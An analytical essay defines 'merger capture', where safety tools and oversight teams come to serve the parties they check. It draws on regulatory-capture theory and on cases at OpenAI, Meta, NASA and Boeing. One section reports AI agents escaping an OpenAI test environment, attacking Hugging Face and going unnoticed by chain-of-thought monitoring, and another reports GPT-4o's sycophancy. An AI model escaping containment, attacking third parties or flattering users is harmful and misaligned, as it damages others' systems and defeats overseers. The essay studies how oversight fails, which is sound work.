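# Merger capture: how safety tools and oversight teams come to serve what they were meant to check

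## What merger capture is and how it differs from other failures of oversight

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research staff under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). According to Chen (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026), the executive taking over leads both groups, so the people who look for dangers in the company's models now share a boss with the people who build them.

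Merger capture occurs when a checker (a tool, team, auditor or regulator whose job is to find and stop unsafe behaviour) comes to serve the goals of the party it examines, because that party has absorbed it or because it can no longer work without that party's help. The term is not established in the literature, and this definition joins ideas that scholars of regulation and writers on AI auditing usually treat separately. "Merger" covers literal cases, such as a company buying the firm that makes its testing tool, and looser ones in which two organisations stay legally separate but one depends on the other.

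Capture is a change in what the checker does, and a shared boss is one possible cause. The OpenAI reorganisation is therefore not evidence that anyone there has checked a model less strictly.

### Three roles, and what a checker needs

Any act of oversight involves a principal, a checker and a checked party. The principal is whoever the checking is for, usually the public, a government or a company's board. The checked party is the system, company or industry under examination. The same people can hold different roles in different relationships. For example, OpenAI's safety staff are the checker when they test a model, but part of the checked party when an outsider reviews the company's safety practices. It also matters who the principal is. A board may want a safety team to prevent lawsuits and embarrassment, and a team that does this very well may still leave the public exposed to dangers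 that nobody would sue over.

A checker needs a place in the process where it sees the product while its verdict can still change something. It also needs authority. The strongest form is stop authority, the power to block or delay a release without the consent of those who want it to go ahead. Finally, it needs money, information about the product, and staff who understand it. The principal or a neutral source can supply any of these. When the checked party supplies one, that party can also withdraw it, and both sides know this.

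Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI companies' models or safety practices, depend on those companies in several of these ways at once. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work, so the company controls the terms. Qualified staff are also scarce, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. It accepts a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and everyone else discloses theirs.

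A checker's dependence on the party it checks grows with how much it would lose if that party withdrew its support and how hard that support would be to replace. An evaluator with twenty clients can risk offending one of them. But if that client is the only company that can grant access to the model being evaluated, the other nineteen can't provide it.

### The older idea of regulatory capture

The worry is older than AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and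 Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein described agencies of this kind in the 1950s. The economist George Stigler then supplied a theory. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state has the power to coerce, which no company has, and an industry can use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed) or fix prices. A cash subsidy is often the least attractive of these, since newcomers would quickly enter the industry to share it. In return, the industry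 gives political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions.

The public loses more than the industry gains. Stigler argues that voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little from any one policy and would have to spend time and effort to find out about it. Elections are also rare, and each one covers hundreds of questions. The industry organises because it has a great deal at stake in the single policy.

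Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more of them, where highways were better, and where the average railroad journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. This pattern fits his theory, but it has other possible explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay the rival explanation that states with long railroad journeys were thinly populated, and so allowed heavier trucks because there were fewer people to endanger. They add that the sweeping deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications a few years after Stigler's theory appeared was hard to reconcile with its stress on regulation as a barrier against competitors.

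The remark in Stigler's article most relevant to merger capture comes near the end. Economists had long denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads, but Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners. He argued that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". His point concerns what commissioners depend on, so it also applies to any checker whose rewards come from the party it checks, even if nobody lobbies that checker.

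Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The phrase grew looser as it spread, and Carpenter and Moss complain that observers came to see capture wherever an industry did well. Under their narrower definition, regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, either in the law itself or in how an agency applies it. They insist on intent because an industry can benefit from regulation for innocent reasons. An agency may drift, officials may make mistakes, two interests may happen to coincide, or a rule that serves the public may also suit the companies. They also demand strong proof and accept that their definition will miss some real cases, because they believe false diagnoses are far more common.

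Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture by comparing how the public fares under the regulation with how it would fare without it. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year if the regulator applied it faithfully. If industry influence cuts the benefit to $40 million, the capture is weak, because the public has lost $60 million but is still better off than with no rule. If industry influence turns the rule into a barrier that costs the public a net $10 million, the capture is strong, and the public would gain if the government abolished or replaced the rule. Because the labels depend on how the public fares, a regulator could act wholly in the industry's interest and still count as weakly captured if the public got some net benefit. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread, and they see it as a reason to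 repair regulation, whereas Stigler's followers saw capture as a reason to abolish it.

The baseline for judging a compromised safety check needs some care, because people act on the verdict. A compromised test that still catches the worst faults is worth keeping and repairing, but a compromised certificate can persuade buyers and officials to drop their own precautions, which may leave them in more danger than if nobody had issued one. Capture in this field also tends to weaken oversight, whereas Stigler worried about industries that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when companies get weaker rules or weaker enforcement, and a captured safety checker will nearly always err by being too lenient.

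### Capture without intent

One chapter in Carpenter and Moss's own book, Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), fits their definition poorly. Kwak asks how the American agencies that loosened the rules on banks before the crisis of 2007–2009 could have been so wrong, and in the direction that banks favoured. His answer is that people absorb the outlook of those they work with, which can happen to regulators who take no bribes and are not seeking a future job in the industry. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on an agency that acts in good faith but depends on companies for its information and lacks the means to review it sceptically. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, saw a related habit among supervisors, who would work with a bank to solve problems when their job was to enforce the rules against it.

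In Kwak's account, interest groups still exploit these influences. Carpenter and Moss count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if companies set out to produce it for their own benefit. Merger capture does not require such intent. It can happen when a company buys or hires its checker to silence it, but it can also result from ordinary decisions about efficiency.

An engineering manager might notice that safety review takes three weeks and that the reviewers spend the first week learning how the system works, and so move them into the engineering group. Reviews get faster, and the reviewers catch some faults earlier because they hear about design changes as they happen. A year later, their promotions depend on this manager's opinion, and any release they delay is also this manager's. Nobody has told them to pass anything, but raising a doubtful case now puts their promotion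 at risk, while letting it go has no consequence for them that they would soon notice.

A disputed report about OpenAI describes similar reasoning. In August 2026 Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed a *Financial Times* story that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in separate teams. According to the story, the company was streamlining before a stock-market listing and wanted employees to concentrate on its core business. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the story and says the team remains. If the *Financial Times* is right, OpenAI reorganised its risk assessors for ordinary business reasons.

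Without the requirement of intent, people can more easily call any decision that pleases an industry capture. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, warns that the charge relieves accusers of having to show why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. Merger capture therefore needs a causal test. The checker must depend on the checked party for something it needs, the checker's conduct must have moved toward that party's goals at the principal's expense, and the dependence must have caused the movement. The test asks whether, on the same evidence, the checker would have decided differently if its place, authority, staff, information or money had come from someone else. This is very hard to answer for a single decision. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes the same difficulty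 for cultural capture, since regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them.

### What resembles capture

A captured checker's errors would change if it stopped depending on the party it checks, whereas an incompetent checker's would not. An incompetent checker lacks the skill to recognise danger, so it passes unsafe systems and holds up safe ones, and it would keep doing both under a new employer and funder. A captured checker may be highly skilled, but its errors tend to favour the party it checks. This pattern alone does not prove capture, because it is easier to overlook a hidden fault than to invent one, so incompetence can also produce too many passes.

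An underfunded checker knows what to look for but cannot examine enough of it. More money without conditions would fix that, whereas more money from the checked party could make a captured checker worse. In practice, underfunding often leads to capture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists shortages of money, capacity and information among outside AI evaluators and argues that the field is exposed to capture by industry. The evaluator with the smallest budget can least afford to lose a client. And if an industry lobbies to keep its regulator poor, the regulator can end up both underfunded and captured.

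A checker may also side with the party it checks because the evidence is good. An auditor who approves nine systems out of ten may have examined nine safe systems. Susan Webb Yackee, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, studied rule-making at the US Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005 and inferred capture from industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence. Wallach objects that the data would look the same if business had won the arguments on their merits. That seems right, and it applies to AI companies too. A long run of approvals, or a safety team that seldom disagrees with the company's engineers, could result from either capture or good evidence.

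Even clear misconduct does not prove that an agency was captured. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the United States until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and there were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts between its officials and the companies it regulated. Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter Wallach summarises, nonetheless concludes that the agency put energy production first because there was a broad public consensus that it should. On that reading, the agency was serving its principal, and cutting its ties to the oil companies would not have removed the instruction to produce more oil.

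## When a safety tool becomes a step in a pipeline built for speed

Software companies build many of their safety checks into a pipeline, the automated series of steps that carries a change from an engineer's computer to the public. The pipeline's owners decide where each check sits and how much authority it has. They usually answer for how quickly changes get through, and they can greatly weaken a check without removing it.

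### From gate to metric

Such a check normally starts as a gate that work must pass before it can continue. Suppose a company installs a detector that scans every change to its product and holds back any that look harmful until a reviewer approves them. This gives the reviewer stop authority over the flagged changes.

The company already measures how long changes take to reach users, so the delay from the new gate shows up within days. Most of the delay comes from false alarms, because harmful changes are rare. Engineers complain, with good reason, and the company raises the threshold so a change must look more suspicious before the detector flags it.

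Some flags still delay launches with deadlines, so the company turns the block into a warning that an engineer can dismiss by typing in a reason. The detector flags the same things as before, but the engineer whose work is late now decides whether to proceed, instead of the reviewer. Engineers write careful reasons for the first few weeks. Later they paste in the same sentence each time, because a team that has dismissed fifty warnings without visible harm has little cause to treat the next one differently.

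Eventually the number of open warnings becomes one figure on a launch dashboard, next to speed, user ratings and revenue. Good results elsewhere can then outweigh a bad safety result, which was impossible when a warning from the detector blocked the launch.

This sequence is simplified, and a real tool may skip steps or start halfway along. But each step addresses a real complaint and brings the company a measurable benefit.

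### What a looser threshold saves and what it costs

Suppose 10,000 changes a day go through the pipeline and 10 of them are harmful. On its original setting, the detector catches 90% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones, so it flags 9 harmful changes and about 100 harmless ones. After the company loosens the threshold, the detector catches 60% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each flag.

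| Per day | Original setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes caught | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| Total flags | about 109 | about 16 |
| Review time | about 54 hours | about 8 hours |
| Harmful changes missed | 1 | 4 |

The company saves about 46 hours of review a day, roughly the work of six people, and lets through three more harmful changes. The saving appears in each day's figures, but the extra misses don't, because nobody flagged those changes. They go unnoticed until they harm someone and someone else traces the harm back to them.

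The detector even seems to have improved. About one in twelve of its flags was correct on the original setting, compared with more than one in three on the looser setting. A manager who judges the tool by how often its flags are correct would call the adjustment a success.

The newer setting might really be an improvement. The original requires about 15 extra hours of review for each extra harmful change it catches. That is too much if a typical harmful change breaks a page layout, but well worth the time if it exposes children's messages to strangers. But users bear most of the harm, while the delay shows up in the figures of the people who choose the threshold.

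A company could look for misses by auditing changes that the detector passed, but the audit would have to be large. On the looser setting, about one passed change in 2,500 is harmful, so reviewers would need about 1,250 hours, on average, to find one. If they checked only 100 passed changes at random, they would find no harmful ones 96% of the time on the looser setting and 99% of the time on the original one, so a clean result would barely help them tell which setting is in use.

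### Testers' doubts against user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through review.

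OpenAI had run automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version so that the company could compare their reactions. In-house experts had also spent time talking to the model. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

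The model generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's deployment process had no test for it, although the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

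Those numbers had another weakness, because OpenAI was partly grading the model on a measure it had just trained the model to raise. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI counted the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

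This is a clear example of a safety judgement treated as one metric among several. It is weaker evidence that such judgements begin with the power to block a release and gradually lose it, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers' opinion ever had that power. The testers did not bend toward the company's goals. They reported a doubt, and other people made the decision. Part of the failure was also ignorance, since a sycophancy test might have turned a vague feeling into a number that could be weighed against the other metrics.

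OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said that it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The promise to block on qualitative evidence matters most, because it would give testers back some power to stop a launch. OpenAI made it within a week of reversing the update, when the harm from ignoring the testers was obvious. It would be harder to keep if testers distrusted a later model that users loved and a competitor was about to launch.

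### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, reviewers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, assessed whether new features might violate privacy, harm minors or spread falsehoods. Product teams could not release an update widely until the reviewers approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

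The reviews had developed under government pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight and suspension of Meta's AI chatbot advertising*, a 2020 FTC order requires a risk assessment for each new or modified product that uses consumer data. An outside assessor also reported on the privacy programme, and Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists the privacy organisation's effectiveness as an independent function among the areas to improve.

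Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then checks for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including ones that involve new risks, but Allyn and Bond report that this review is no longer the default and that the product team decides whether it happens. EMARKETER cited an earlier report in The Information, a technology publication, that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

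Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger saw room to streamline the reviews but objected to pushing automation too far.

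Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for novel and complex issues, and audits the automated decisions. In its *Privacy Progress Update*, the company also says it has invested more than $8 billion in privacy since 2019 and has over 3,000 people working mainly on it. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, gave the fullest defence in an interview covered in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman said. People write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or the rules do not cover, goes to a person.

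Sherman called the reporting a mischaracterisation but confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as deciding. A person who writes a good rule has in effect decided the cases they foresaw. For cases nobody foresaw, users depend on the product team to fill in the questionnaire accurately and on the software to detect that no rule fits. The documents Allyn and Bond saw covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. This is compatible with automating only low-risk decisions, since a youth-safety review can be routine, but only if the system correctly separates routine cases from dangerous ones.

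The audits are meant to catch sorting errors. Their value depends on how many automated approvals Meta examines and how it picks them. As the threshold example shows, a small random sample will usually contain no errors even when the system makes many.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) relayed a memo in which Michel Protti, a senior privacy executive, said that moving from manual to automated reviews had made outcomes more accurate and reliable. People would still review high-risk and novel products. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported the same explanation, that technology could now handle the routine work.

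By March 2026 the new arrangement was official policy. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI usually does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and focus on difficult cases. The stated goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". Protti reports earlier detection and more consistent safeguards, but gives no figures for harmful launches caught or missed.

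Meta has continued to face outside pressure. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26* (2026) cites the 90% figure in a warning about changes to the algorithms that shape what voters see. Later in August, US state attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement would bring in an independent auditor with wide access and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. It needs court approval, and the announcement does not mention the automation of risk reviews.

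There is good evidence that Meta moved authority from reviewers who could hold back an update to product teams that in most cases check their own compliance. There is very little evidence on whether more harmful products are now released. Meta's critics base their case on incentives and experience, while Meta relies on its own description of the results.

### The monitor that was not running

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

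The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day, and made this public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about a week. The research groups METR and Redwood Research separately examined part of the episode.

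OpenAI might have detected the agents' activity sooner with a tool it already had. It had long monitored models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works, for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused on employees' use of models for coding rather than on research workloads such as the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

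That estimate is for OpenAI's current system, which the company has expanded since the incident and improved with knowledge of what to look for. The monitor of early July might not have done as well, but the estimate suggests that coverage was a large part of the problem. The wish to measure full capability does not seem to explain the gap either, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff need not spoil such a measurement the way a filter that blocks dangerous actions would.

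Earlier, on 27 June, a separate cybersecurity tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had compromised it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again.

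An alarm about hacking during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation, which may be why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. In practice the June alert was only a warning, since the run would continue unless somebody took responsibility for stopping it.

OpenAI has since reversed that default for serious alerts. It says it has extended chain-of-thought monitoring across reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations for its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody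 answers. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research described several flaws in the monitoring system as it had stood up to 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was already extending its coverage during their review, and said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

The new default will slow research, because every alarm that staff cannot explain within half an hour now interrupts an experiment. OpenAI seemed willing to make such sacrifices just after the incident. The newsletter thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI had paused training of its next model for two weeks, along with a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. In a quieter year, researchers will find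 it much easier to count the hours lost to false alarms than the breaches the alarms prevented.

None of this establishes capture. A company can leave a monitor off some workloads because it misjudged where the danger was, and OpenAI's report contains no sign that anyone weakened the monitor to protect the research schedule. The June decision looks more like a routine exception, but it was a single judgement by staff who had a plausible reason.

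### Integration without subordination

The monitoring failure is an argument for putting safety tools inside the pipeline. Even an automatic tool cannot check work it is not connected to, and one that people must remember to run will miss whatever they forget or would rather not submit. The GPT-4o case also supports this argument. OpenAI's researchers were already working on emotional reliance, but their work was outside the deployment process and so did not affect the launch.

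Coverage can matter more than accuracy. In the earlier example of 10 harmful changes a day, suppose the strict detector, which catches 90% of the harmful changes it scans, is outside the pipeline and teams send it only half of their work. It will catch between four and five of the 10. The looser detector, built into the pipeline and run on every change, catches six. The strict detector catches more only if teams submit more than two-thirds of their changes, assuming they submit harmful and harmless ones at the same rate. If they hold back the changes most likely to cause trouble, it does worse.

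An integrated check can also happen earlier. Protti says that Meta's system finds problems while engineers are writing the code, when a fix is usually easy and no launch date is at risk. Such a check can also handle many reviews. Meta conducts tens of thousands a year. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. Harbath added that such systems also need human checks and balances.

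A safety tool becomes subordinate to the pipeline when the people responsible for speed control it, mainly by setting its threshold and overriding its results. If the manager responsible for launch speed can adjust the threshold, they will see the 46 hours saved but not the three extra misses. Someone without a launch target could set it instead, after the principal says how much review time preventing one harmful release is worth. The launch manager could still argue for a looser setting, but would have to persuade someone who also answers for the misses.

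Overrides need similar care. A company cannot ban them, because a false alarm may hold up an urgent security repair. But an engineer dismissing a warning about their own late project is very different from a reviewer releasing it after hearing the engineer's case. A written reason helps only if someone outside the project reads it and can refuse the override. Meta could have met this standard while keeping its software and instant decisions, by leaving reviewers free to review any project they chose. It seems to have kept something similar for Europe. According to an internal announcement that Allyn and Bond saw, its Irish headquarters retains decision-making and oversight for products and user data there.

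OpenAI's new pause rule does reasonably well on both counts. It sets the threshold in advance, at 30 minutes and conclusive evidence of a false alarm, and it involves safety and security staff as well as the researchers whose experiment is at stake. But all of these people work for OpenAI, which decides whom they report to and who gets promoted.

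## When the oversight team works inside the organisation it oversees

An employer can weaken an internal safety team without changing any of its findings, because the employer controls the resources the team needs for its work and what happens to the findings.

### What the employer controls

At an AI company, much of a safety team's budget is computing power, since testing a model means running it many thousands of times. Suppose a team plans 400 test runs before a launch 50 days away, and each run occupies one cluster of chips for a day. With ten clusters, the team finishes in 40 days. With five, it has finished only 250 runs by launch day and must either ask for a delay or report on those. If it reports without a delay, it will leave out anything the other 150 runs would have revealed, even though nobody told it to call the model safe.

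A company can also weaken its oversight team gradually through staffing. It can leave posts empty when people quit, or offer the best evaluators more attractive work on products. After a year the team may have the same name and duties but half the experience.

A safety team's reporting line affects who hears about a problem. If the team reports to the head of research, a warning that would delay a project may reach the chief executive only if the manager running that project passes it on.

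The employer can dismiss people too, and one dismissal can influence everyone who stays. Colleagues will try to work out what the dismissed person did wrong. If the employer doesn't explain, cautious people will avoid anything that might have been the reason.

Managers can ignore a team that only gives advice. A team that can block launches has more power, but each time it blocks one it annoys the people who set its budget. Some organisations choose an arrangement in between, in which managers must answer the team's objections in writing or only the board can overrule the team.

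### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who feared damage tried several times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests.

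The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, examined both the foam strike and how NASA organised its safety work. It found that the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. NASA headquarters had a safety office that set policy and gave advice, but it did not direct the people who did the checking.

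Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. The board said they could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering work or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information. The board thought cost and schedule could easily sway safety discussions in these conditions, even if nobody intended it.

NASA had received similar advice after the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, when a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created an office, but the board found that the agency had not given it the responsibility the commission intended.

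The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant waivers from technical requirements. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. The power over anomalies mattered because foam had come off on many earlier flights, and each safe landing had made it easier for managers to treat the foam as a maintenance problem when it was a danger to the crew.

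It is hard to say how much the funding arrangement contributed to the disaster. The engineers who wanted pictures also worked for NASA and its contractors, and at first they spoke up anyway. A separately funded safety office with no analysts might have had just as little to contribute. The board based its case on a pattern that lasted through two accidents, and did not show that anyone withheld an objection to protect a budget.

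The later arrangements had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its top safety official both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The officials had no veto in practice, but Griffin had heard their objection and had to answer for the decision.

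### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees examine designs and aircraft and approve them on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages these delegates. The FAA has relied on company engineers for decades, but it used to deal with them individually. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own delegation unit under FAA oversight.

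In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Elwell testified after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

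In a report published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. At least four delegates knew about this and did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of delegates, in which 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The delegates responded two years before the first crash, so hindsight didn't influence their answers. But "potential" pressure is a loose term, and the figures don't show how often anyone approved something they thought unsafe.

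Pressure on delegates was not the only problem. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Making every delegate a government employee would not have fixed either problem.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve individual delegates and gives them advisers at the agency. It also lets the FAA fine company supervisors who interfere with the delegates' work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

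These changes helped, but Boeing could still influence its delegates. In 2021 the FAA surveyed 32 of them, and roughly a third described obstacles to acting independently. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegation unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs.

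The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It stopped letting the company issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with company and agency staff taking alternate weeks. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025. If Boeing's staff consistently found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA's staff found in similar aircraft, that would be a reason to suspect leniency.

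### OpenAI's promised compute and closed teams

Boeing's delegates get their authority from the FAA. An AI company's safety team usually has only the authority the company gives it, and the company can close the team at any time.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and the team was disbanded. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research teams.

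Leike said publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had not invested enough computing power in controlling advanced AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share of computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in a post also signed by the chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

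Florida later sued OpenAI and Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI gave the problem only 1% to 2% of its computing power, and that researchers noted they were working on the company's older and weaker chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

These percentages may have different bases. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If its total compute later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, and Florida's figure could describe a promise that OpenAI had kept. But tenfold growth seems unlikely in the ten months that the team existed. OpenAI also planned to use the compute over four years and expected many teams to contribute, so some of it could have gone to people outside Superalignment.

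The wording therefore gives OpenAI some room to argue that it did not break the promise. The promise also gave the team little protection, because outsiders did not know the size of the total and the team had to rely on the company to hand over its share.

By August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, less than a year after replacing Aleksander Mądry. OpenAI said it had distributed preparedness work across several teams and moved governance to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Such short terms give leaders less time to grow close to management, but also less time to build the standing they would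 need to oppose it.

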